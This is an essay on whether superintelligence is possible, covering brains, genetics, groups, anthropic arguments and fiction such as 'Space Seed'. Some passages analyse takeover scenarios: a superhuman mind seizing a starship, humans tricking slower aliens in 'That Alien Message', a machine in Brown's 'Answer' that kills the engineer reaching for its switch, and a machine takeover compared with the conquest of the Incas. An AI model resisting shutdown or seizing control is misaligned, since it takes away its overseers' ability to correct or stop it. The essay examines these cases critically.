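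However, neuron counts do not neatly rank species by intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues reported 257 billion neurons in one adult male elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for controlling movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and reasoning, had only 5.6 billion, against 16.3 billion in people. The researchers took this as support for the idea that people are cleverer because they have more neurons in the cortex.

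Whales are a problem for the idea that humans are the smartest animals because they have the most cortical neurons. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) studied ten long-finned pilot whales and estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. This is almost twice the human number. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019) gives an even higher estimate for the killer whale.

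These estimates are uncertain. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 neurons per whale and scaled up. Ridgway and colleagues report a suspicion that an implausibly high figure for the harbour porpoise came from sampling too few cells. Even for people, three studies reviewed in *The uniqueness of the human brain* give averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons. Whale neurons may also do less than ours, since they seem to have simpler branches and fewer connection points.

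No test has shown that whales think better than people, but nobody has a fair test. Whales cannot light fires or write anything down, so their lack of technology is poor evidence about their intelligence. Other animals beat us at particular tasks. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed five numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second and then covered them. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, touched the covered numerals in the right order about 80% of the time, while university students managed about 40%. People who practised the task later did as well as Ayumu.

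### A threefold difference, and culture

People have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees and have visited the Moon, but much of the difference between what the two species have achieved must come from accumulated culture. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours and no writing, farming or metal tools, so brain size cannot explain the difference between their achievements and ours. Another threefold increase in neurons would therefore not necessarily bring another advance of the same kind.

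*Small steps for mankind* describes the view, associated with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, that our species is exceptional because of culture that builds up over generations, not because of individual intelligence. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of writing, which let people leave "training data" for each other and become smarter in practice.

An experiment published in 2007 supports part of this view. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, which involved space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got 74% right and the chimpanzees 36%. Two-year-olds' brains are still developing, so adults might have outscored the chimpanzees on the physical problems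 too. The result still suggests that people start with a particular talent for learning from others.

Culture without a suitable brain is not enough either. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son, and continued for nine months. She learned to use a spoon and respond to spoken commands, but she never learned to speak.

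Larger brains and richer culture probably each made the other more useful, so it is impossible to separate their contributions. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* raises a further difficulty for the cultural account, since the benefits of exchanging information may not be enough on their own to outweigh the disadvantages of large brains and group living.

The comparison with apes therefore shows that a modest change in the brain, together with culture, can produce abilities that apes cannot acquire at all. But we cannot infer from it what would happen if brains tripled again in a species that already has language and libraries.

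### Exceptional people

By definition, no person can be a superintelligence, but exceptional people can show how much ability varies among brains that are nearly the same size and use the same amount of power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the correlation between brain size and intelligence among people is only about 0.2, so size accounts for about 4% of the variation in intelligence.

The best long-term evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Ordinary school tests cannot separate able children from extremely able ones, because both get nearly everything right. Stanley therefore gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which American students normally take at about 17. He and his successors enrolled more than 5,000 people and sent them questionnaires over the following decades.

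One report covers 1,650 participants who had scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. By their early fifties they had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university.

The most selective group consisted of 320 people who, before they were 13, had scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal section. About one child in 10,000 could score this high. By age 38, 44% of them had doctorates, compared with about 2% of American adults. A separate programme at Duke University found 259 equally able children, and 37% of them had doctorates by 40. Even within the top 1%, higher scorers went on to publish and patent more than lower scorers.

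The study has no comparison group of lower-scoring children who were equally ambitious and well supported. Many participants also received extra teaching or skipped school years, and a high score may itself have brought opportunities. The figures therefore don't measure how much ability alone contributed, but they make it hard to argue that extra ability stops helping just above the average.

John von Neumann (1903–1957) is the usual example of someone beyond this group. He gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical foundation, proved the first major theorem of game theory, helped design the explosive lenses of the plutonium bomb and wrote an early description of the stored-program computer. The physicist Hans Bethe, who later won a Nobel Prize, wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated a species superior to man.

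Von Neumann's limits are informative too. In the 1920s he worked on proving that mathematics is consistent. In September 1930, at a conference in Königsberg, he heard Gödel announce his theorem about unprovable truths. Within about ten weeks von Neumann had worked out the further result about consistency on his own and wrote to tell Gödel, who had already submitted a paper containing it. Few people could have derived it that quickly, but Gödel had seen the main point first, on a problem von Neumann had studied for years.

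Most of the evidence about von Neumann's ability comes from colleagues' most remarkable stories about him, and nobody compared him systematically with other people. His work is still good evidence that a 20-watt brain can do leading research in several fields at once. A machine with that level of ability in every field would come close to the individual threshold for superintelligence. But his biography can't show whether much greater intelligence is possible, because it would look the same whether he was near the upper limit or far below it.

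### How much could better genes add?

The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in *On the Genetic Architecture of Intelligence and Other Quantitative Traits* (2014) that human genes leave room for far greater intelligence. His argument depends on the claims that thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence by a small amount and that their effects mostly add up.

Suppose there are 10,000 such variants, each with a better and a worse version, and that a coin toss decides which version a person gets. The average person will have 5,000 of the better versions. The standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically differ from the average, is

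√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50.

Someone with all 10,000 better versions would therefore be 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 standard deviations above the average. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is worth 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points, so this person would be about 1,060 points above the average. Hsu doubts that a score in that range has a definite meaning, but he expects such a person to be far more capable than anyone who has ever lived.

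He also cites breeders' results with other traits. A commercial chicken from a 1957 strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms at eight weeks, and one from a 2005 strain, raised on the same feed, weighed about 4.2 kilograms. Selection took the birds far outside the original range within fifty years, but it also left many of them with weak legs and overworked hearts.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimate what parents could gain by choosing among embryos created through in vitro fertilisation. The average gain from choosing the best of ten is

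15 × √(R²/2) × 1.54.

R² is the share of the variance in IQ that a genetic predictor explains. The formula halves it because only about half of a population's genetic variation occurs between siblings. The number 1.54 is how many standard deviations the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is above the mean, on average. The gain is about 11.5 points (15 × 0.5 × 1.54) if R² is 0.5, and under 4 points if R² is 0.05.

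| Share of variance explained (R²) | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 0.20 | 5.5 points | 7.3 points | 11.9 points |
| 0.50 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

The table shows that each additional embryo adds less to the gain. None of these gains would take a typical child outside the ordinary human range, since about one person in five already scores at least 11.5 points above average.

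Larger gains would need repeated selection. Shulman and Bostrom consider making eggs and sperm from the stem cells of a chosen embryo, combining them into new embryos and choosing again, without waiting for the embryos to grow into adults. They estimate that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten could raise IQ by as much as 130 points. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown out of stem cells, but nobody has done this in humans.

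Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested the idea with the predictors then available. They simulated embryos by combining the genomes of real people, and calculated that selecting the embryo with the best genetic score would add an average of about 2.5 IQ points if selecting for IQ, or about 2.5 centimetres if selecting for height. They also looked at 28 large families with adult children. The child with the best genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and in five that child was shorter than the family average.

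Studies within families have since given another reason for caution. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) used data from about three million people to build a genetic score that explains 12% to 16% of the variance in years of schooling. When they accounted for the parents' genes, the child's own genes had only a little over half the apparent effect. Parents provide a home as well as genes, and a score can reflect both. Embryos from the same parents would grow up in the same home, so selecting among them could use only the effect of their own genes. In the same year, Laurence Howe and colleagues compared 178,000 siblings and found that genetic effects on cognitive ability also shrink within families.

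Companies have made larger claims. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the start-up Heliospect was offering couples a gain of more than six IQ points. Achieving this by choosing among ten embryos would require a predictor that explains about 13% of the variance in IQ and works as well among siblings as among unrelated people.

All these studies concern the range found among real people, and Hsu's argument goes far beyond it. In the coin-toss model, all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would have had between about 4,660 and 5,340 of the better versions. Nobody has observed what happens between 5,340 and 10,000. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch, so effects that simply add up among ordinary people may not do so beyond that range.

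Height shows how the extrapolation can fail. Thousands of variants affect it too, with effects that mostly add up, and one genetic standard deviation is about six centimetres. An increase of 100 standard deviations would produce a person nearly eight metres tall. That person would weigh more than 80 times as much as an average person, on bones with only 20 times the cross-section, and could not stand. Intelligence may not have a comparable structural limit, but a larger or more active brain would still need more energy and cooling, and variants that help in an average brain could interfere with each other in an extreme one.

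Even a tenth of the distance Hsu describes, ten genetic standard deviations, would put someone at about IQ 206, slightly above the highest score we would expect among everyone who has ever lived. The best combination of genetic variants has probably never occurred in a human, because only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations have. People somewhat smarter than von Neumann are therefore probably possible in principle. Engineered superhumans remain fictional, though, and the argument gives much weaker support for a mind that greatly exceeds him in virtually everything.

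### Companies, markets and science

Organised groups do things that no individual can. In 2015 two teams at the CERN laboratory published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in a paper with 5,154 authors. No one person could have designed the detectors, built them and analysed the data in a lifetime. *Eureka!* notes that technologies are often the product of many people's gradual improvements. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* goes further, describing societies as "collective brains" in which an innovation doesn't need a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't need a particular neuron.

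Simultaneous discoveries fit this picture. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, as Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. But much of what a society achieves still depends on individuals understanding it. At least one physicist usually understands a new theory, whereas a neuron cannot understand the thought it contributes to.

Groups, like people, also differ in general ability. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues put 699 people into groups of two to five, which brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements and negotiated. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in their scores. The average intelligence of a group's members was only weakly correlated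 with this factor (0.15). Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and if nobody dominated the conversation.

Later researchers disputed this. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed several of the data sets in 2017 and found little support for a single general factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies the same year, in which members' IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups. In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They found good support for the factor and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill.

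Even if Woolley's factor is real, it compares groups with other groups. Whether a group can outdo its best member depends on the task. In 2006 Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave 760 students a code in which each of ten letters stood for a digit. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts to crack it than the best of an equal number of people working alone. But when brainstorming, four people who meet usually produce fewer ideas than four who work separately and combine their lists, partly because only one person can talk at a time.

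In 1999, in a public test, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game against "the World" on a Microsoft website. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had a day per move, and the World chose its moves by vote, with advice from four strong teenage players. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, proposed an original tenth move and co-ordinated much of the analysis on the World's discussion board.

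The game lasted four months, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into another. He won after 62 moves. Near the end a delay kept one of Krush's recommendations off the website, and the voters picked a move that lost quickly. Kasparov had also been reading the World's public discussion.

The World played far better than its average member could have, but tens of thousands of people together still did not match Kasparov. Most of them contributed only votes, and chess is hard to divide into parts that different people can solve separately. One game is too little evidence to tell how strong such a team might become with better organisation. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a difficult theorem, and a few dozen of them found one in about six weeks. The mathematicians could check each other's steps, so they could use a good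 idea without a majority voting for it.

Markets combine information from even more people, but in a much narrower way. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch. By the end of the day, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had fallen by about 12%, and those of the other main contractors by about 3%. Investigators later traced the disaster to the boosters. Traders had collectively picked out the right company within hours, but an engineer could not have learned from share prices that a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. A market therefore resembles a specialised system. Markets also make mistakes, such as overpricing American mortgage bonds before the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

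A company or a scientific community is much broader. It can give chess problems to its best chess player and legal problems to its best lawyer, and on work that can be divided among people, it can outperform any one member. With enough time, world science probably meets the individual threshold in many domains, but not when one person must produce a single insight or when the answer has to come within a minute. It can't meet Bostrom's collective threshold, because that would require humankind to outperform itself.

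Groups are nevertheless the best natural evidence that superintelligence is possible. They show that a system can outperform each of its members at many kinds of intellectual work, even when no member is superhuman. If machines can reach the human level, many of them could presumably work together in the same way, perhaps with fewer problems from delays and meetings. We can't infer from existing groups how far such machines could surpass present-day science.

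### No sign of aliens

If superintelligence were possible and useful, some older civilisation might have built one, and we might be able to see its effects from Earth. Astronomers have found no such effects. Roger Griffith and colleagues (2015) searched about 100,000 galaxies for unusual heat and found no galaxy in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight.

The lack of any sign of alien superintelligence is evidence against its possibility only to the extent that we should have expected to see one. Jason Wright and colleagues (2018) estimated that searches for alien radio signals had covered a tiny fraction of the possible range, about the same as the volume of a large hot tub compared with that of the Earth's oceans. A superintelligence might also stay near where it originated, or produce nothing we would recognise.

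Life may be rare. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord (2018) accounted for how little is known about the origin of life and intelligence, and estimated a 39% to 85% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. If we are, we would see no signs of other civilizations whether or not superintelligence is possible.

The argument would also imply that radio transmitters are impossible, since astronomers have found no alien ones. The absence of any sign of aliens is evidence about how often civilisations arise, survive and spread, but it has little bearing on what physics allows them to build.

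### Pereira's anthropic argument

In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) instead uses anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist as observers. For example, suppose 95% of people have one version of a gene and 5% have another, and you know which version you have but not which is common. You should bet that yours is, because most people who make that bet will win.

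Bostrom's general rule, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if you were a random sample from all observers of the relevant kind. A refined version samples moments of experience, so a long life counts for more than a short one. Pereira points out that animals are a problem for both versions. If mice and fish are conscious, people are a tiny minority of observers, and a randomly chosen observer would almost certainly not be human.

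He therefore adds a weighting. Each moment counts in proportion to the amount of consciousness in it, so one human moment may outweigh a great many mouse moments. His argument then has three premises:

1. If anyone creates one superintelligent AI, many will follow.
2. If there are many, their minds will make up most of all the consciousness there ever is.
3. We should expect to be typical samples of consciousness, so superintelligent AIs probably do not make up most of it.

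He concludes that we will probably not create one.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose two histories of the universe are equally probable. Minds like ours have half of all consciousness in the ordinary history, but only a thousandth in the other, because superintelligences have so much of it. A random sample is 500 times more likely to be a mind like ours in the ordinary history, so finding ourselves human would cut the probability of the superintelligent history from 50% to 0.2%.

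Pereira says a single enormous AI would dominate consciousness just as many AIs would. Simulations full of human-like minds, run by superintelligences, might offset that dominance, but he argues that simulations have less computing power than the universe containing them and would probably hold fewer minds. The philosopher John Searle argued that no digital computer could be conscious, in which case machines would not count as observers. Pereira disagrees, and adds that people could build a conscious AI from something more like biological tissue.

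The last reply is not enough, because the argument needs superintelligences to actually be conscious, not just capable of consciousness. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, and a universe full of unconscious superintelligences would not surprise a human observer.

The weighting is also open to doubt. Pereira introduces it because humans would otherwise be untypical, then uses our typicality as a premise. One could just as well conclude from the number of mice and fish that we shouldn't expect to be typical. He suggests that integrated information theory, which assigns a number to the amount of consciousness in a system, might provide the weights, but scientists do not agree on that or any other theory of consciousness.

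The effect disappears under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, which counts our existence as evidence for histories with more observers. In the example, if the human amount of consciousness is the same in both histories, the superintelligent one contains 500 times as much in total. This makes it 500 times more likely to include us, which exactly cancels the factor of 500 against it. Philosophers still disagree about which rule is right, and each leads to some strange conclusions.

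Assuming that one is typical can also mislead people who live early. A farmer in 5000 BC could have argued in the same way that the human population would never reach billions, because if it did, he would be among an untypical few. He would have been wrong, although most people who ever use the argument might be right.

Pereira says the argument identifies no particular obstacle, and that we might fail to build a superintelligence because we destroy ourselves first or because the work is harder than people imagine. He also applies the argument to the whole universe, where it requires only that superintelligences do not dominate. A few could exist on scattered planets without making us atypical, and even one would show that superintelligence is possible.

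## What can a story such as Star Trek's "Space Seed" tell us?

Nobody has bred or engineered a person far cleverer than von Neumann, but writers have invented many such people. One of the best known is Khan Noonien Singh, the villain of "Space Seed", an episode of the American science fiction series *Star Trek* that NBC first broadcast on 16 February 1967. Many people first picture a mind better than ours through characters like Khan, and it is easy to think that we have seen what such a mind would do.

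### The episode

In the 23rd century, Captain James Kirk's starship *Enterprise* finds an old ship from Earth adrift. Dozens of people aboard have been in suspended animation for nearly two hundred years. Their leader, Khan, wakes first. He is one of a group of "supermen" whom scientists bred in the twentieth century. In 1993 they seized power in more than forty countries, then began to fight among themselves.

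While he recovers, Khan asks to read the ship's technical manuals. Kirk agrees, seeing it as a "common courtesy" to a man two centuries out of date, according to a recap on Reactor. Khan learns enough from them to take over the ship, but he also needs help. He gets it from Marla McGivers, the ship's historian, who is attracted to him. He wakes his followers, seizes the *Enterprise* and shuts Kirk in a decompression chamber, threatening to suffocate him unless the crew obey.

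McGivers then changes her mind and frees Kirk. He and his first officer, Spock, flood the ship with anaesthetic gas. Khan escapes the gas and tries to blow up the ship. He claims to have five times Kirk's strength, but Kirk beats him in a fist fight. Kirk leaves Khan, his followers and McGivers on a wild planet.

Earlier, Kirk tells Spock that the supermen were merely aggressive and arrogant. Spock replies that their makers overlooked that "superior ability breeds superior ambition."

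### What the writers stipulated

A viewer might take three lessons about superior minds from the episode:

- Scientists can produce people far superior to everyone else.
- Such people can master a starship from its manuals, but an ordinary captain can still outwit and outfight them.
- Great ability makes people want power.

The writers invented all of this, and the script's history suggests that they were not working from a theory of intelligence. In the first outline, which Carey Wilber wrote in August 1966, the sleeper was Harold Erickson, an ordinary criminal in exile who wanted to free his gang, seize the *Enterprise* and become a pirate. Kirk was already marooning him on a planet by the second draft, before the producer Gene Coon proposed making him a genetic superman who had once ruled part of Earth. Spock's line therefore explains an ambition that the writers had first given to a man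 of ordinary ability.

*Star Trek*'s writers were also flexible about how the supermen came to exist. "Space Seed" attributes them to selective breeding, which the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge said could not have worked so quickly. Breeders took half a century to quadruple the weight of a chicken, and people have only about two generations in that time. Later *Star Trek* writers changed the explanation to genetic engineering but kept Khan much the same.

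Even if the events of "Space Seed" were real, Khan would not qualify as a superintelligence. In a line that Business Insider quotes, Kirk calls the supermen "Stronger, braver, certainly more ambitious, more daring", but does not mention intelligence. Khan learns fast, but we never see him greatly outdo people in science, law or most other kinds of thinking.

### Generalising from fictional evidence

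The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls treating invented events as if someone had observed them "generalization from fictional evidence". He coined the term in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he explains the mistake and complains that more than half the time, when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

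Yudkowsky argues that these people treat the films as historical cases. They ask whether a very smart AI didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone they might use to ask about a war on another planet. Few of them think the films are prophecies.

Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. Someone remarked that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think that connecting brains to computers would increase intelligence much. As evidence, they cited one of his novels, in which the most advanced character, Tunç Blumenthal, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that Blumenthal had never existed, and that the only thing to explain was why Vinge had written him that way.

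Stories are also a biased sample of what could happen, because writers choose events that people will enjoy. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Few people would enjoy watching that, though it may be more probable than a heroic victory over robots.

A storyteller has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can say "I don't know" or give several outcomes different probabilities. Yudkowsky parodies a story told in probabilities with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Every detail a writer adds makes the whole story less probable. If five independent events all happen in a plot, and each had an even chance, the probability of all five happening was only 1 in 32.

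A familiar story can also make people skip the work of deciding which possibilities to consider. Suppose it takes 100 yes-or-no answers, or 100 bits, to pick out one future as detailed as *The Matrix*. There are about 10^30 such futures, and the first 98 answers reduce them to four. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put us all in capsules, as in the film, has jumped to the last four without answering the first 98 questions.

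Another essay, *Argument from fiction* (2007), describes how writers put morals into stories by having a character obey or disobey a rule, then rewarding or punishing the character to suit their own beliefs. The essay cites a comic's version of the tale of the hen who bakes bread without help, in which she eats it all and the other animals starve. Their deaths reflect the storyteller's view of laziness and are not evidence about real farms. Spock's line about ambition has the same weakness, since the writers made the supermen start a war and then had Spock explain it.

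We would need to study real people to find out whether ability breeds ambition. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is at least the right kind of evidence. Many of its participants earned doctorates, which takes some ambition, but that ambition is very different from wanting to rule a quarter of the world.

### Stories as thought experiments

Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, defends science fiction as a source of thought experiments for engineers and philosophers. Scientists have learned from invented cases before. Galileo asked what would happen if heavy stones fell faster than light ones and someone tied one of each together. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is also heavier, so it should fall faster. Both cannot be true, so the assumption that heavy stones fall faster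 must be wrong.

In a thought experiment about falling stones, nobody has to drop them, because the conclusion follows from the reasoning. In most stories, the conclusion follows from what the writer decided would happen. A story can still expose an assumption that people did not know they were making. Hipple discusses Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), in which engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets and ask whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies. An engineer leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses it shut. The story is not evidence that a machine could do this, but it may make readers notice that they had assumed someone could switch the machine off.

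In "Space Seed", Kirk treats Khan with a courtesy that would be harmless with most guests. It becomes dangerous only if the guest learns much faster than Kirk expects. The crew guard Khan's door, but they are vulnerable because one of their colleagues wants to help him. Other officers admire him too, and Baker (2014) notes in *Khan Noonien Singh* that they call him "the best of the tyrants" even as they disapprove of what he did. Anyone who assumes that everyone would resist a more capable being has to consider why these people might not.

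A simple way to test an argument based on the story is to check whether it holds without the story. It would still be good advice to find out who a stranger is before giving him the manuals, but the claim that "superior ability breeds superior ambition" would have no support.

Stories are weaker still as evidence about what is possible. At best, a story shows that an idea is coherent, which is the weakest of the four meanings of "possible", and it may not show even that, since audiences follow time-travel plots that contradict themselves. Critics who call superintelligence science fiction are right that no story can show it to be possible, but the argument for it is based on brains and physics. In the online discussion that produced the sorcerer-king, one participant granted that stories sometimes inspire people or make useful analogies, but said they have almost nothing to do with the reasons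 for thinking superintelligence achievable.

### Should Kirk's victory reassure us?

"Space Seed" does not show that ordinary people would find a way to win, though it is tempting to read it that way. *Star Trek's "The Ultimate Computer" and Today's Fears About AI* (CounterPunch, 2023) draws similar reassurance from another episode, in which a computer takes control of the *Enterprise* and attacks friendly ships. At the end, the ship's doctor remarks that compassion is "the one thing no machine ever had" and may keep people ahead of machines. The article strongly agrees, and adds that although *Star Trek* is fiction, it "assures us that humanity will survive and prosper".

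Kirk was the hero of a weekly series, so he was going to survive whether Khan was slightly cleverer than him or a thousand times cleverer. Because Kirk's victory was equally probable in both cases, it isn't evidence for one over the other. Khan's early success isn't a good reason for alarm either, because an hour of television needs a villain who nearly wins.

Khan's cleverness was also limited, because his plans had to be ones that the writers could invent and the audience could follow. Hipple quotes a 2012 lecture in which Vinge said that it is hard to write about superhumanly intelligent characters, because much of what they do would not make sense to normal humans. Writers can partly get around this by spending weeks on a plan that the character thinks of in seconds, or by making the character's guesses come true. Khan overlooks the anaesthetic gas because the writers needed him to, so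 his mistake doesn't show that a real superhuman intelligence would make a similar one.

The story's outcome later changed. In 1967, exile seemed to have solved the problem of Khan. Fifteen years later, the producer Harve Bennett wanted a more compelling villain than the first *Star Trek* film had offered, so he brought Khan back in *The Wrath of Khan*, in which Khan escapes from his planet.

### How a machine would differ from Khan

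Khan is a human being with some improvements, so even a real Khan would be a poor model for a machine.

| | Khan | A machine |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A modified human brain | Any design that engineers can find and build |
| Size and power | One skull and perhaps 20 watts | A whole building and a power station |
| Copies | None, and each new follower needs years to grow up | As many as there are computers to run them |
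| Motives | Human ones, shaped by evolution | Whatever its design and training produce, if it has any |
| Physical needs | Air, food and sleep | Electricity, cooling and working hardware |
| Ways to act | His own hands, and people he persuades | Only the equipment and people it can reach |

Some of these differences favour the machine and others favour Khan. Anaesthetic gas wouldn't affect a computer, but cutting off its electricity would stop it unless copies were running elsewhere. Khan can also walk to the engine room, whereas a computer could reach it only through a robot body or a network connection.

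Spock's line that superior ability breeds superior ambition applies especially poorly to AI. People's abilities and ambitions might be linked because both come from a long history of competing for food, mates and status. A chess program can beat every human player but has no ambition to do anything else.

### "That Alien Message"

The year after his warning, Yudkowsky published his own story about superior minds. In *That Alien Message*, the average person has an IQ of 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern visible only from Earth. The pattern stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, and another batch arrives ten years later.

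Scientists work out that each batch is a picture of a world with different dimensions from ours. By the third picture they understand much of its physics. Much later they discover that the senders are slow, rather dim aliens, and that our universe is probably a simulation on an alien computer. Humanity pretends to be stupid, talks the aliens into giving it access to their internet, and tricks one of them into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. This takes people half a billion years, but only three days pass for the aliens.

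While "Space Seed" gives the audience Kirk's point of view, Yudkowsky puts his readers on the side of the faster minds, so they can see how little the aliens understand what is happening to them. The story is meant to illustrate his argument that people are nowhere near the limit of what can be learned from a given amount of data. That limit exists because each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. In principle, 20 well-chosen bits are enough to pick one possibility out of a million, and a single picture in the story contains over four million bits, although many are repetitive.

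This argument is about how much room there is above human intelligence, and it doesn't depend on the aliens. But the ideal learner Yudkowsky describes, like AIXI, could not run on any real computer, so he shows that the limit is high but not how close to it a real machine could get.

Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He does not claim that it would have confirmed the theory. It might think of relativity, but it could not confirm it from the video. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes the apple's fall by roughly one part in a billion, and a picture 1,000 pixels high is about a million times too coarse to show that.

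The ending depends even more on what the author stipulates. Half a billion years in three days means people think roughly 60 billion times faster than the aliens, while the crude comparison between processors and neurons gave a ratio of only 10 million. Yudkowsky also makes every powerful AI that people try to build melt, and says he needed this to keep human characters in the story.

### Cases that really happened

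The economist James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2025), which compares a machine takeover with the colonisation of Australia, uses real events rather than fiction. "Space Seed" could simply state that a small group had seized forty countries, but Miller describes how the Bolsheviks took control of Petrograd in October 1917 by occupying telephone exchanges, bridges, railway stations and government buildings. Historians can check whether this happened and argue about why it worked.

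In a historical case, researchers can also find causes that do not fit the analogy. Miller cites Francisco Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with a few hundred Spaniards, and compares them to "a small, cognitively superior system". Miller also says that Pizarro exploited a civil war and that disease had already weakened the population. The Spaniards had horses and steel weapons too. They were not individually cleverer than the Incas, so their success is better evidence about weapons, disease and organisation than about intelligence.

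Miller chose cases that ended in disaster, but others can look for the ones he left out. He includes Hernán Cortés, who completed his conquest of the Aztec capital in August 1521. Four months earlier, Ferdinand Magellan had landed on the Philippine island of Mactan with a few dozen armed men, and the islanders killed him. A historian would have to count both cases to estimate how often a small force with better weapons wins.

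No historical case includes a superintelligence, so Miller's examples concern what might happen if one existed, not whether one could. His only evidence from AI itself is that he wrote the essay with extensive help from an AI system. He says that he could not have written it otherwise and concludes that "we have already left the realm of speculative fiction". The system is real, but many people could have helped him write a comparable essay, so his experience shows that AI can be a capable assistant, which is far short of a superintelligence.

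## What would count as a real demonstration?

Unlike a story, a public trial of a working machine could show that superintelligence is possible. But the judges would be people, and a superintelligence would by definition be far better than they are at nearly everything they had to judge. A child who has just learned to add can't mark a university mathematics exam, and it isn't obvious how people could tell a mind far above their own from one that merely sounds impressive.

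### Checking is often easier than finding

People can judge some work they could never have done, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1, a 21-digit number, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays looking for those two factors, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm them in an afternoon.

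The verification gap is how much harder it is to find an answer than to check it. Where the gap is wide, a person of ordinary ability can assess a far more capable thinker by checking its answers.

A mathematical proof can be much harder to find than to check, if a computer does the checking. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After years of work, twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all the computer calculations it relied on. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof in a form that proof-checking software can read, and in 2014 the software confirmed every step. People can now accept the result without trusting Hales, but they have to trust the software and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, because the software would also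 accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

A win in a game is even easier to check. A beginner who knows the rules of chess can confirm a checkmate without understanding any of the winner's moves. But a win only shows that the winner was better than that opponent at that game, and some games have no clear winner. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) notes that "superhuman" is hard to interpret in games where one player's gain need not be another's loss. Two negotiators, for example, can both get a better deal than they expected.

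Dated forecasts are easy to check too, once the date arrives. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return in 1758. A farmer near Dresden saw it on Christmas Day that year, 16 years after Halley died. Judges can compare forecasters who give probabilities by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so overconfidence can lead to large penalties.

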